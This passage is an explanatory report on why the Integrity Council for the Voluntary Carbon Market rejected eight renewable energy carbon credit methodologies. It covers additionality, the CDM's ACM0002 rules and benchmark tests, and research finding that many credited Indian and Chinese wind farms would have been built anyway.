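# The Integrity Council's Rejection of Renewable Energy Carbon Credit Methodologies

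## Carbon credits and additionality

In August 2024 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), an independent non-profit that sets a quality threshold for carbon credits, announced that credits from eight existing renewable energy methodologies could not carry its label. Its Governing Board had decided that the methodologies did not assess rigorously enough whether projects would have gone ahead without income from credits, according to the ICVCM's *Carbon credits from current renewable energy methodologies will not receive high-integrity CCP®*. The eight methodologies covered about 236 million unused credits, or 32% of all unused credits on the voluntary market.

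A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has supposedly avoided or removed. On the voluntary market, companies buy credits by choice, usually to offset their own emissions. According to Offset Guide, a reference website for buyers, a company's use of a credit must leave the world at least as well off as if the company had cut its own emissions instead.

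### From wind farm to retired credit

A company that wants to build a wind farm and sell credits from it is called the developer. It first chooses a methodology, which is a rulebook for one type of project. The methodology sets out which projects qualify, how a developer must show that a project needs credit revenue, and how to count the tonnes. The developer applies these rules to its own project in a long project description. An outside auditor checks this work by reading the documents, visiting the site and interviewing people affected by the project, and then writes a report.

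That report goes to a crediting program, a body such as Verra or Gold Standard that issues carbon credits. If the program's staff accept the report, they register the project. Programs can use methodologies written by other bodies. Verra explained in its response to the Council's decision that all the renewable energy methodologies active in its program in 2024 came from the Clean Development Mechanism, the Kyoto Protocol's crediting system for projects in developing countries.

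Registration makes the wind farm eligible for credits, but the number depends on its output. The developer meters the electricity and multiplies it by the tonnes of carbon dioxide that each megawatt-hour presumably saves elsewhere on the grid. At 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 1,000 megawatt-hours would yield 800 credits. An auditor checks these figures too, and the program then issues the credits into the developer's account on a registry, a ledger of who owns which credits. The developer can sell them to a company that wants to use them or to a trader. Some developers sign sales contracts as early as the planning stage to lock in a price.

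The last step is retirement, when the owner permanently withdraws the credit from circulation and counts the tonne towards its own climate claim. The Council's figure of 236 million refers to unretired credits, which are still available to buy and claim.

Passing both audits does not guarantee that a credit is sound. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines*, a reply to critics of carbon auditing, describes the auditor's job as determining whether a project has credibly followed the rules, not inventing them. An auditor can therefore do careful, honest work and still approve worthless credits if the methodology admits projects that never needed the credit revenue.

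Critics and carbon programs also disagree about whether auditors are impartial. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the law professor Cary Coglianese point out that developers choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who rejects many credits can expect to lose business. Programs earn more when they issue more credits, and buyers want credits to be plentiful and cheap, so nobody involved gains from strictness. Verra answers that the party seeking certification pays for the audit in almost every industry, and that accreditation and oversight protect independence. Giles and Coglianese are more convincing about incentives, since oversight by a program that also profits from volume is a limited safeguard. But even a fully independent auditor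 would have to apply the methodology as written, which is a good reason for a body like the Integrity Council to examine the methodologies themselves. It grants its label only where it has approved both the program and the methodology.

### What additionality means

The eight methodologies failed the additionality test. A reduction in emissions is additional if it would not have happened without the incentive of carbon credit revenue. This revenue need not be the only reason for a project, and it hardly ever is for a wind farm, which also sells electricity. But it must be decisive, meaning that the developer would not have built the project without it, all else being equal.

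Additionality is easy to judge in some cases. A landfill operator that must capture methane under an enforced law would do so without credits. A factory that installs efficient lighting because lower power bills repay the cost does not need credits either. Burning off methane that leaks from an abandoned coal mine is the opposite case. It earns the owner nothing except credits, so where no law requires it, credits are almost certainly the reason for doing it. Grid-connected wind and solar power fall between these extremes. Offset Guide suggests that buyers should question a renewable project that earns 95% of its revenue from electricity and 5% from credits. Such a project could still be additional if the last 5% lifted its return above what its investors required, but often it would have been built anyway.

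Additionality is a claim about cause and effect, as Gillenwater (2012) argues in *What is Additionality?*. It compares the actual world with one in which the developer faced the same costs, laws and electricity prices but had no prospect of selling credits. No one can observe this second world, which is called the baseline scenario.

A wind farm is additional if it would not exist without revenue from carbon credits. A common mistake is to call it additional if emissions are lower than they would be without the wind farm. Nearly every wind farm passes that test, because the test assumes the point in dispute, that the wind farm would not otherwise exist. Gillenwater finds this circular reasoning in the Clean Development Mechanism's official definition, which refers to emissions "in the absence of the registered CDM project activity", and in several other standards of the time.

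An additionality claim concerns the time when the developer decided to invest, because that is when the prospect of credits could have changed the decision. Programs typically assess additionality once, when a developer applies for registration. If wind farms later become common in the region, an earlier one does not become non-additional, since it may have been a risky venture when its owners committed their money. Twenty years of reliable generation does not make a wind farm additional if its owners would have built it anyway, and metered output is not evidence of why they built it.

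### A buyer with 100 tonnes

Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, buys and retires 100 credits from a wind farm, and reports net emissions of zero for the year. Suppose also that the local power grid would emit 1,000 tonnes without the wind farm and emits 900 with it, so the credits exactly match the wind farm's effect on the grid. The table compares this purchase with the alternative, in which the company cuts its own 100 tonnes and buys no credits.

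| | Company cuts its own emissions | Company emits and retires 100 credits | Extra emissions from using credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm needs credit revenue | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 tonnes | 100 + 900 = 1,000 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| Wind farm goes ahead anyway | 0 + 900 = 900 tonnes | 100 + 900 = 1,000 tonnes | 100 tonnes |

In the top row, the credits offset the company's emissions. The atmosphere receives 1,000 tonnes either way, so the company's claim is fair. In the bottom row, the wind farm would have cut the grid's emissions whatever the company did. The company's 100 tonnes are therefore not offset, and its claim of zero is wrong by 100 tonnes.

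The wind farm in the bottom row generates as much clean electricity as the one in the top row, and people who live downwind of a coal plant benefit just as much. But it does not offset the company's emissions, because it would have been built without the credits. Waste therefore matters more here than in an ordinary subsidy. A government that subsidises a wind farm that needed no help wastes money, but a company that buys credits from the same wind farm may also keep emitting in the belief that it has paid for a reduction elsewhere.

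### Three questions that run together

People arguing about renewable energy credits often confuse three questions: whether a project is good for the climate, whether it happened because of the credits, and whether a given test can determine whether it did.

A wind farm's climate benefit depends on what its electricity displaces. A program that misjudges this may issue 100 credits for a true saving of 50 tonnes. Such measurement errors can occur even when a project is wholly additional. The Council was also concerned about errors of this kind in how the methodologies estimated the grid's emissions.

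Carbon credits caused a wind farm to be built only if the developer would not have built it without them. A project can greatly benefit the climate even if it would have been built anyway, and this becomes more common as wind power becomes more profitable. The existence of the turbines therefore does not show that credits caused them to be built.

Trexler, Broekhoff and Kosloff (2006), in *A Statistically-driven Approach to Offset-based GHG Additionality Determinations*, describe additionality as a thought experiment that no one can definitively answer. Even developers may not know whether they would have gone ahead without credits, and those who do know have an incentive to say they needed them. Programs therefore substitute questions that can be answered, asking whether the law already requires the project, whether it would be profitable without credits, and whether similar projects are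 already widespread. The answers are evidence of what the developer would have done, but they sometimes mislead.

Additionality tests can err in two ways. A test may pass a project that would have gone ahead anyway, which produces what Trexler and colleagues call "phantom reductions", or it may reject a project that needed the money, which they call a lost opportunity. Making a test stricter generally reduces the first error but increases the second. Only phantom reductions falsify a buyer's claim, but a lost opportunity may mean that a wind farm is never built. Trexler and colleagues consider the balance between the two a decision for policymakers, which technical refinements cannot settle.

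How far an additionality test can be trusted also depends on how many of the proposed projects need credits. Suppose a test passes 90% of the wind farms that need credits and wrongly passes 10% of those that do not. If 500 of 1,000 proposed wind farms need credits, the test passes 450 of them and 50 of the others, so one in ten approved projects does not need credits. If wind power becomes cheaper and only 100 of the 1,000 need credits, the same test, applied just as carefully, passes 90 of them and 90 of the others, so half of the approved projects do not need credits.

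Trexler and colleagues worried about this on a much larger scale. Using rough figures for the Kyoto market of the time, they estimated that if the world offered five billion tonnes of non-additional reductions and tests wrongly passed 10% of them, 500 million tonnes would enter a market with total demand of only about 700 million tonnes. They also expected non-additional projects to arrive first and sell at the lowest prices, because their owners have no extra costs to recover beyond the paperwork. If that is right, a modest error rate does more damage than it appears to, because these projects undercut those that need a higher price.

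### An unproven project and a non-additional one

In the ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Renewable Energy* (2024), the Board attributed its decision to the difficulty of using the existing methodologies to "reliably determine" additionality. A methodology can have this flaw even if many of the projects using it did need credits. The document also notes that the Council does not assess individual projects, and that some projects might be additional even in a group that is largely competitive without carbon revenue.

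Verra described this more favorably, saying that the Council had acknowledged that many renewable projects are likely additional. The Board's observations support only the weaker claim that some might be. The Council also did not find that 236 million credits are worthless, although critics of the market can misread the decision that way. It did not estimate how many of the credits failed to represent real emission reductions, and a credit without the label may still represent a tonne that would otherwise have been emitted.

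Buyers choosing among the 236 million credits could not use the methodology's approval to tell which wind farms needed the money, as the approval was meant to let them do. Developers whose projects were additional lost access to the label because of weaknesses in rules they had not written. A better test could restore that access. The ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Renewable Energy* (2026) records that in April 2026 the Board approved a stricter methodology for the same kinds of power plant, subject to conditions. If the Board had found in 2024 that no such plant needed credits, a better test could not have identified any additional projects.

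## The first crediting rules for wind, solar and hydro power

In the early 2000s, developing countries had few wind farms and hardly any large solar plants, partly because of cost. A wind farm burns no fuel, so its owner pays for almost everything before selling any electricity, while a coal plant's owner pays much of the cost later, when buying coal. Expensive loans and cautious lenders therefore hold back wind more than coal. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) offered income from carbon credits, which could offset some of this disadvantage.

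The Kyoto Protocol set up the CDM in 1997 so that industrialised countries could meet part of their emissions targets by paying for reductions in developing countries. In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021) liken the CDM to a subsidy program, except that developers receive credits instead of money and sell them to regulated companies abroad. Hydro and wind power came to dominate the program, with 27% and 24% of all credits. Calel and colleagues cite an estimate that the CDM supported more than $90 billion of renewable energy investment in developing countries, about 13% of the total.

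The case for helping hydro was weaker. Governments in developing countries had subsidised and built large dams well before the CDM existed, as Cames and colleagues (2016) point out in *How additional is the CDM?*, a study for the European Commission. Yet developers of dams and wind farms used the same methodology and additionality test.

### What ACM0002 required

The CDM Executive Board's *ACM0002* (2004), the methodology for large plants that feed a grid, took effect in September 2004. The Executive Board, which supervises the CDM, built it from eight proposals that developers had drafted for particular projects. The projects were wind farms in Jamaica, Colombia and Egypt, hydro plants in Mexico and Panama, a geothermal plant in Indonesia, and plants in Brazil and India that burn sugar-cane waste. It was easier to believe that these early projects needed help than to believe the same of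 the hundreds of wind farms the CDM later registered. Calel and colleagues count 472 in India alone.

The third version of ACM0002, the CDM Executive Board's *Consolidated baseline methodology for grid-connected electricity generation from renewable sources* (2005), covered wind, solar, geothermal, wave and tidal power. A hydro plant qualified if it ran on the natural flow of a river, or if it used an existing reservoir without enlarging it. The developer also had to define the boundaries of the grid and have data on the power plants that supplied it. A project that replaced fossil fuels on its own site could not use ACM0002, because without the project the site might have kept burning them.

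ACM0002 covers additionality in a single sentence, which directs the developer to a separate document, the CDM's additionality tool. Nearly everything else in ACM0002 concerns how to count tonnes of emission reductions.

To count them, the developer needs a baseline scenario, which ACM0002 supplies ready-made for new plants: other power plants, some existing and some not yet built, would have generated the same electricity. The number of credits then follows from a short formula:

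credits = net electricity supplied to the grid (MWh) × grid emission factor (tonnes of CO₂ per MWh)

The full version subtracts the project's own emissions, but for most renewable plants these count as zero. Geothermal plants are the main exception, because their steam carries carbon dioxide and methane out of the ground. Developers could ignore emissions from building the plant.

The last part of ACM0002 covers monitoring. The developer meters the electricity every hour, records it every month and checks it against sales receipts. The developer must keep the data until two years after the project stops earning credits.

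These rules made the electricity figure hard to fake. But the baseline assumes that other plants would have supplied the power without credits, so the formula gives a project the same number of credits whether or not its developer needed them. Excluding projects that would have been built anyway therefore depends on the additionality test.

### Operating and build margins

The grid emission factor has to reflect two ways a wind farm reduces emissions. When the wind blows, the grid operator turns down a plant that is already running. Over several years, the extra supply may also remove the need to build another plant. ACM0002 estimates these effects separately, as an operating margin for existing plants and a build margin for new ones, and then averages them.

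On a hypothetical grid, coal and gas plants generate 10 million MWh a year and emit 10 million tonnes, while hydro plants generate another 2.5 million MWh and emit nothing. Hydro plants are so cheap to run that an operator would rarely turn them down to make room for wind. The simplest version of the operating margin therefore leaves out hydro, nuclear and other plants with low running costs, and averages emissions per MWh across the rest. For this grid, the result is 1.0 tonne per MWh.

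For the build margin, the developer looks at what others have recently built. It takes either the five newest plants or the newest plants that make up 20% of generation, whichever group generates more. Suppose the five newest plants generate 3 million MWh, of which 2.4 million come from coal at 1.0 tonne per MWh and the rest from hydro. That is more than 20% of the total, so the developer uses these five, and the build margin is 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.8. By default the two margins have equal weight:

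grid emission factor = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 tonnes per MWh

Developers could propose other weights if they gave evidence for them. They could also choose among four ways to calculate the operating margin. The CDM Executive Board preferred the most detailed, which averages, for each hour, the emissions of the plants that the grid operator calls on last to supply the final 10% of generation. Developers could use a cruder method if they justified it, but the simple average above was allowed only where cheap-to-run plants supplied less than half of the electricity. On a grid with more hydro, operators might well turn down a hydro plant at times, and wind power would then avoid no emissions. One of the other methods adjusts for this. If cheap-to-run plants would be turned down in 20% of hours, an operating margin of 1.0 falls to 0.8.

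To calculate the build margin, developers had to leave other CDM power plants out of the sample of new plants. This is right if those plants were built only because of credits. But if their owners would have built them anyway, leaving them out makes the grid look dirtier than it would have been without the CDM. Wrongly approving one project as additional could therefore give later projects too many credits, even if those projects were additional themselves.

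### Testing the return on investment

The CDM Executive Board's 2004 *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* required the developer to list realistic alternatives to the project, including the same project without CDM registration. Alternatives that broke an enforced law were excluded, and if only the project itself remained, it was not additional. The developer then had to show that the project would be a poor investment without credits or that some other barrier would stop it. Either argument was enough, as the third version of the tool made explicit in 2007. The last step was to check whether similar projects were already common.

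Cames and colleagues report that over 90% of renewable energy projects used the investment argument, usually through benchmark analysis. This compares a project's expected return without credits to a benchmark, the return investors normally require. If the expected return is lower, the project counts as unattractive.

The 2004 tool defined the benchmark as the standard market return for projects of similar risk, rather than the return a particular developer hoped for. A developer could calculate the benchmark from government bond rates plus a risk premium, or from the terms that banks and investors demanded for comparable projects. It could use its own cost of capital only if no one else could have carried out the project, such as an upgrade to its own plant, and it had to show that it had used the same figure before.

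### A 50 MW wind farm

An illustrative 50 MW wind farm generates 30% of its full-power output over a year because the wind does not always blow. That is 50 × 0.30 × 8,760 hours = 131,400 MWh. With the emission factor of 0.9 calculated above, the farm earns 118,260 credits a year.

The wind farm costs $60 million to build and lasts 20 years. It sells power at $60 per MWh, which brings in $7.884 million a year, and costs $1.5 million a year to run. Ignoring tax, that leaves $6.384 million. Its return, r, is the interest rate at which 20 such payments are worth exactly the $60 million that the owner spends at the start:

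60 = 6.384 × [1 − (1 + r)⁻²⁰] ÷ r

This gives a return of about 8.6%. If credits sell for $10 throughout, they add $1.183 million a year and raise the return to about 11.1%. The wind farm passes as additional because it exceeds the 10% benchmark only with the credits.

The result could easily change, because credits bring in only 13% of the wind farm's total revenue, or $9 on top of the $60 it earns from selling each megawatt-hour. An error of $5 or $6 in the expected power price therefore matters almost as much as the credits. The table shows how the return without credits changes with the developer's assumptions.

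| Assumption changed | Return without credits | Result against a 10% benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | Additional |
| Power price of $63 instead of $60 | 9.4% | Additional |
| Building cost of $57 million instead of $60 million | 9.3% | Additional |
| Both of these changes together | 10.2% | Not additional |
| Power price of $66 instead of $60 | 10.3% | Not additional |
| Output at 33% of full power instead of 30% | 10.3% | Not additional |

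If the developer privately expects to sell power at $66, it would build the wind farm without credits, for a return of 10.3%. But if it writes $60 in its application, it passes the test and receives 118,260 credits a year for reductions that would have happened anyway. An honest developer that underestimates future power prices could also receive such credits.

The choice of benchmark matters too. At 8%, the wind farm would fail with every assumption in the table, including the original ones.

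### How much freedom developers had

To guard against fragile results, the 2004 tool required developers to vary their main assumptions within a realistic range. The investment argument counted only if the project stayed unattractive across that range. A strict auditor who raised the power price in the example by 10% would have found that the project no longer passed.

In practice this check was weak. Cames and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 projects and found that none of the developers had considered two important inputs changing at once. In the example above, a 5% change in either price or building cost does not overturn the result, but the two together do. Nearly all the developers also argued that even a 10% change in one input was implausible, which let them set aside results like those in the last two rows of the table.

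Some inputs were hard to manipulate. A signed contract with a turbine maker fixes much of the building cost, and an auditor can read it. Forecasts of electricity and credit prices are much easier to adjust. Developers became more open about their figures. Over 80% of the projects that Cames and colleagues sampled gave detailed data, compared with fewer than half in a similar review in 2007. But an auditor who can reproduce a calculation still cannot tell whether the developer used the same numbers when it decided to invest. Some developers reported preparing one analysis for the CDM and another for lenders, and the CDM did not require them to declare that the information they submitted was true.

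Developers of the Chinese wind farms that Cames and colleagues studied had much less choice over the benchmark. About 99% of the projects used 8%, a figure from 2002–2003 government rules for assessing retrofits in the power industry. That stopped developers from picking a convenient number, but nobody had shown that Chinese wind investors required an 8% return. A state-owned power company might well have accepted 6% to meet a political target or secure its energy supply. In India, most developers used their own companies' required returns, which varied more and were higher on average.

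Developers of most of the Chinese wind farms reported returns of 6% to 7% without credits and 8% to 10% with them. Very few of the reported returns with credits were just below 8%, while many were just above it. Cames and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because developers whose projects fell short even with credits never applied. But when they recalculated the returns with a uniform credit price of €10, the median across all registered projects, many of the wind farms no longer reached 8%. For about 70 projects with returns of only 4% to 6% without credits, developers had assumed prices as high as €17. More than half of the Vietnamese hydro projects they analysed would also have missed their benchmarks at €10.

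Cames and colleagues do not treat these patterns as proof of manipulation. Assuming a high credit price supported the claim that a project needed credits to go ahead, but it could not have disguised a profitable project, because it does not affect the return without credits. Still, a developer who built a wind farm expecting €10 per credit, and so a return below 8%, evidently did not require 8%. If so, the benchmark was wrong, and the wind farm might have gone ahead without any credits.

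The original tool had a fifth step, in which developers explained how registration would overcome the project's financial problems. Many took this to mean they had to show that credits lifted the return above the benchmark. The CDM Executive Board had removed the step by 2007. After that, a project only had to show that its return fell below the benchmark without credits. If credits in the example sold for $5 instead of $10, the wind farm would still pass, even though its return with credits would be just under 10% and, by the test's own logic, nobody should build it.

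### Barriers other than profit

Developers who did not want to base their case on financial returns could use barrier analysis instead. The 2004 tool listed several kinds of barrier, such as banks refusing to lend for an unfamiliar technology, a shortage of trained technicians in the country, or the project being the first of its kind in the region. The developer had to show that the barrier would stop the project without CDM registration but would not stop at least one alternative, such as a coal plant. Anecdotes could support the argument but were not enough on their own.

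This approach accounts for obstacles that benchmark analysis leaves out. For example, a wind farm may look profitable on paper but not go ahead because no local bank will finance it. However, every large investment faces obstacles, and it is hard to prove that a particular one would have stopped the project. According to Cames and colleagues, early applicants could cite a barrier without solid evidence that it would have prevented the project, and some people in the market claimed that a good consultant could get any project registered this way.

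It was also unclear how credits would help projects overcome barriers. Cames and colleagues give the example of a wind farm exposed to severe sandstorms. Credit revenue can't prevent the storms, but it could pay for repairs or compensate investors for the risk. The developer would then need to show how much money was enough, which would again require an analysis of returns.

In late 2009, the CDM Executive Board issued new guidelines that required developers to treat any barrier that money could overcome as a cost in the investment analysis. Before 2010, about 24% of registered projects had relied on barriers without an investment analysis. From then on, only 1% or 2% did. *Assessing the additionality of CDM projects* (Schneider, 2009) reviewed 93 registered projects and concluded that the tools for showing additionality needed substantial improvement.

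### Simpler rules for small plants

Plants of up to 15 MW could use a shorter methodology called AMS-I.D. The simplified rules were meant to reduce paperwork costs, which are a heavier burden on small projects because they earn few credits. For monitoring, the CDM Executive Board's *Indicative simplified baseline and monitoring methodologies* (2006) required a small wind farm only to meter its output.

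The number of credits again depended on electricity output and an emission factor, but the developer could choose between two factors. One was the average of the operating and build margins, and the other was the average emissions of all the electricity currently on the grid. On the imaginary grid described above, these come to 0.9 and 0.8 tonnes per MWh. A 10 MW wind farm generating 26,280 MWh a year would earn 23,652 credits with the first and 21,024 with the second. The rules called for a "conservative" calculation but did not require developers to use the lower figure.

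Additionality was also easier for small projects to show. The CDM Executive Board's *Attachment A of Appendix B* required an explanation of why at least one barrier would have prevented the project. The barrier could be financial, technological, due to prevailing practice, or of another kind, such as limited managerial capacity. Small projects did not have to check whether similar ones were already common. Many auditors apparently found this too lenient. According to the Board's summary of submissions, some submitters complained that auditors often insisted on an investment analysis even though the rules required only proof of a barrier.

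### Adoption by voluntary programs

Like Verra, ACR is a voluntary crediting program that borrowed the CDM's methodologies. It approved them for projects in developing countries and, after a review, in the United States. ACR's *Grid connected electricity generation from renewable sources* records that the program later stopped accepting them for new projects and withdrew its approval of ACM0002.

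Verra's program adopted the CDM's additionality tests along with ACM0002 and AMS-I.D. CCQI (2024), a project by the research institute Oeko-Institut and two environmental groups to rate the quality of carbon credits, found that large wind, solar and hydro projects in the program could use either the CDM's additionality tool or its "positive list" of technologies that qualify automatically. Small projects could use the CDM's simplified guidance. Companies that bought Verra credits from wind farms were therefore often relying on the same calculation of returns, with the same soft inputs, as buyers of CDM credits.

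Verra's rules on timing were looser than the CDM's in one respect. From August 2008, CDM developers had to notify the authorities within 180 days of a project's start that they wanted credits. This could not prove additionality, but it excluded developers who learned about credits only after their turbines were running. Under the Verra rules that CCQI assessed, a wind farm could complete its first audit up to two years after it began reducing emissions, and the developer did not have to state publicly, before deciding to invest, that it was counting on credits. However, Verra required developers to attest that their information was accurate, which the CDM did not.

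## What studies of credited wind farms found

An auditor in 2008 could check a developer's arithmetic but not what the developer would have done without credits. Later researchers have better evidence, because they know which wind farms other developers built without credits. If an uncredited wind farm was plainly a worse investment than a credited one nearby, the credited one would probably have been built without credits too.

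### Comparing neighbours in India

Calel and colleagues applied this idea to 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013. The CDM had registered 476 of them, according to the study's published 2025 version (472 in the 2021 draft). The researchers traced each wind farm to its village, used hourly wind data to estimate how much power a standard turbine would generate there, and estimated the distance to the nearest grid connection.

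"Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?" compares credited wind farms with uncredited ones built in the same state and year. This avoids calculating each wind farm's profit, which would have required uncertain figures like those developers put in their applications. The paper calls a credited wind farm "blatantly inframarginal" if it was at least as large, at least as windy and at least as close to a grid connection as an uncredited one. An inframarginal project is one that would have gone ahead without its subsidy, and these are blatant cases because someone built a wind farm that was no better in the same state without credits.

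The rule works only if all three features make a wind farm more profitable. More wind means more electricity from the same turbines, and a shorter connection needs less cable and loses less power. Size helps because planning costs, which came to nearly 8% of the average project's cost, are mostly fixed, so a larger wind farm spreads them over more megawatts. Size did not bring a higher price for electricity, since Indian states paid every wind farm built in a given year the same price, and turbines cost about the same per megawatt in large and small wind farms.

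Two wind farms in Gujarat illustrate the rule. In 2011, developers completed a credited 91.8 MW wind farm at Jangi and an uncredited 7.5 MW one at Surajbari, ten miles away. The wind at Surajbari was weaker, so each megawatt of capacity there would deliver about 5% less power, and the site was three miles farther from a substation. Under the rule, if Surajbari was worth building without credits, then Jangi was also worth building without them.

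Calel and colleagues found at least one such comparison for 257 of the 476 credited wind farms (54%). These 257 accounted for about 27 million of the 53 million credits approved for Indian wind power (28 million in the paper's introduction), or 52%. If regulated companies used all of these credits to emit more, global emissions rose by the same number of tonnes, roughly what seven coal-fired power plants emit in a year.

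The CDM database did not list the number of credits for about half of the wind farms, mostly smaller ones, so the researchers estimated it from capacity. These estimates hardly affect the flagged wind farms' share of credits. When the researchers counted the missing figures as zero, the flagged wind farms still had 21 million of 41 million credits.

### A lower bound, if the comparisons are fair

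The rule can flag a credited wind farm only if someone built a worse one without credits in the same state and year. In a state where every developer obtained credits that year, it would flag none of them, however profitable they were. Uncredited wind farms missing from the database can only lower the number flagged. The 219 wind farms that the rule did not flag are therefore not known to be additional, and some or all of them might have been built without credits.

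However, 52% is a lower bound only if the wind farms in each pair were otherwise alike. A developer might have chosen a large, windy site to make up for a cost that CDM officials knew about but that does not appear in the data. Calel and colleagues checked for such differences and found few. Credited and uncredited wind farms received similar electricity prices, stood on similarly rugged land and were about equally likely to have a paved road or a bank branch in the village.

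The researchers also repeated the analysis with stricter rules, and the table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of simulated lotteries that would have awarded fewer credits to flagged wind farms than the CDM did (explained below).

| Rule for flagging a credited wind farm | Share flagged | Credits (millions) | Lotteries that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 54% | 27.0 | 99.6% |
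| Ignore uncredited wind farms whose developers had already received CDM support | 44% | 22.5 | 95% |
| Require two worse uncredited wind farms, not one | 31% | 14.4 | 80% |
| Compare only wind farms with turbines from the same manufacturer | 27% | 6.5 | 59% |
| Compare only wind farms in the same village and year | 13% | 4.2 | 70% |
| Compare only wind farms of almost equal capacity | 10% | 2.5 | 98% |
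| Main rule, but count only part of each flagged wind farm | 54% | 8.3 | 28% |

The lower figures do not mean that the other wind farms needed credits. The village rule, for example, leaves most wind farms without a comparison, because many villages had only credited or only uncredited wind farms.

But the results for wind farms of equal capacity reveal a weakness, which is that most of the main finding depends on size. Without credits, the developer at Jangi might have built a smaller wind farm, perhaps because it could not raise enough money for 91.8 MW. To allow for this, Calel and colleagues counted each flagged wind farm only up to the capacity of the largest worse one built without credits. That leaves 8.3 million credits, or about 16% of the total. They consider this far too cautious, since larger wind farms cost less per megawatt, but if that assumption is wrong, the minimum is 16%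 rather than 52%.

Some of the uncredited wind farms may also be poor evidence, because a developer that committed its money expecting credits, and was then refused them, might have finished the wind farm because it had already spent so much. Calel and colleagues therefore go too far in treating completion after an unsuccessful application as proof that a wind farm did not need credits. They identified 124 such cases among 870 uncredited wind farms, so this probably affects only a minority of the comparisons.

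The most convincing check uses about 200 successful applications that the researchers could not match to any wind farm. If developers abandoned these projects because they were unprofitable even with credits, few should look better on size, wind and distance than wind farms built without credits. Only 6.8% did, compared with 54% of completed credited wind farms. Some of the 200 may have gone ahead in a different form, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless those three factors indicate which projects are profitable.

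### Why a lottery would have done better

Calel and colleagues also compared the CDM's choices with random selection. They simulated 100,000 lotteries among all the wind farms built in India, each drawing as many wind farms per year as the CDM had registered. In 67% of the lotteries, fewer flagged wind farms received credits than under the CDM. In 98%, the flagged wind farms selected had less total capacity than those the CDM registered, and in 99.6% they received fewer credits.

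A lottery would pick more and less profitable projects in proportion to their numbers. The CDM did worse than a lottery, so it must have favoured the more profitable ones. Calel and colleagues trace this to the Indian authority that had to approve each application first. It judged projects by their contribution to sustainable development, and a large wind farm on a windy site contributes more. According to leaked US diplomatic cables, a senior official of the authority, who also chaired the CDM Executive Board, publicly acknowledged that it took developers at their word on additionality. The cables also indicate that developers had to arrange finance before applying, which would have held back those with less profitable projects.

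Later checks did little to correct this. Auditors requested registration for nearly every project that a host country had approved, and the CDM Executive Board accepted more than 95% of these requests. In the last year of the Kyoto Protocol's commitment period, the board had to decide on nearly 15 requests a day. Consistent with this explanation, only 43% of the 124 wind farms completed after unsuccessful applications would have been flagged if they had received credits. The process therefore tended to turn away the projects that looked less profitable.

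The finding that many wind farms did not need credits is better supported than the comparison with a lottery. When the researchers counted only part of each flagged wind farm, the CDM did better than most of the lotteries. Its record still looks poor for a program meant to select projects that needed credits.

### What the other wind farms would have had to achieve

The CDM might still have reduced emissions overall if the wind farms that did need credits made it easier to build others, for example by training engineers, attracting suppliers or showing banks that wind power was a safe investment. The flagged wind farms may have had the same effect, but they would have had it without credits.

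The 219 remaining wind farms received about 25 million credits. To make up for all 53 million, they would have had to save 53 ÷ 25 = 2.12 tonnes for every credit. According to Calel and colleagues, even if all 219 were additional, they would also have had to cause half of India's uncredited wind capacity to be built. The researchers cannot rule this out, but they tested for one local form of the effect by comparing each credited wind farm only with others completed in the previous 12 months, which it could not have helped. The results hardly changed.

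Research on China gives some reason to doubt that learning effects were large. In *Gone with the wind*, Hayashi, Huenteler and Lewis (2018) studied 312 credited Chinese wind farms from the industry's years of rapid growth. They found that accumulated experience did not improve the wind farms' output, increase the size of their turbines or reduce turbine costs. Early projects may still have had other benefits, such as making lenders more confident, but learning by doing is one of the main ways they are supposed to help later projects.

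### Returns on Chinese wind farms

Calel and colleagues considered studying China but could not identify any wind farms there without CDM support. Chan and Joern Huenteler did find some. In a chapter of Chan's *Essays on Energy Technology Innovation Policy* (2015), they report that 80% of Chinese wind projects from 2007 to 2012 received CDM finance, which left the rest for comparison.

Chan and Huenteler calculated the rate of return of every project, as developers did for benchmark analysis, the CDM's usual test of whether a project needed credits. They used one financial model for all the projects, with detailed estimates of wind speeds at each site, rather than relying on each developer's own forecasts. If the test had worked, the credited wind farms should have had lower returns before credit revenue than those built without credits. Chan found no evidence that the credited farms were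 any less financially viable.

In a later summary, *The Additionality of Carbon Offsets in the Chinese Wind Sector*, Huenteler and Chan (2016) add that the average return and the spread of returns were very similar for credited and uncredited projects throughout the period. More than half of the credited projects also closely matched an uncredited one on every characteristic the researchers could observe.

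Credited wind farms had larger turbines than uncredited ones and used more foreign equipment, and developers were slightly more likely to build them in areas without existing wind farms. A developer that would have built a wind farm anyway might still have spent its credit revenue on better turbines, so *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) goes too far in arguing that these differences can be attributed to the CDM only if the projects were additional. But companies that can import advanced turbines may also be better at completing CDM paperwork, so the difference in technology does not show that credits paid for the upgrade.

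The Chinese government, as quoted in He and Morse's *Lessons from controversy (2)*, said that the country's wind power would not have developed as quickly without the CDM. The government had an interest in saying so, but comparing the returns of credited and uncredited wind farms does not prove it wrong. If CDM money helped build up turbine factories or reassured banks, uncredited farms would have benefited too, and both groups would look equally profitable. Huenteler and Chan themselves say they cannot estimate the CDM's effect on the whole sector, but think it was plausibly large.

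The Chinese government also influenced the price that wind farms received for their electricity. A lower price made more wind farms look unprofitable without credits, so critics suspected the government of keeping prices down to obtain CDM money. He and Morse acknowledge the incentive but reject the claim that China manipulated prices. If the critics were right, though, the government might have paid more for wind power without the CDM, and many of the credited wind farms would have gone ahead anyway.

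### From no difference to a score of zero

Probst and colleagues used the Chinese results in a review of 14 studies covering 2,346 credited projects of several kinds. For each type of project, they calculated what share of the credits represented real emission reductions:

achievement ratio = additionality × tonnes reduced ÷ credits issued

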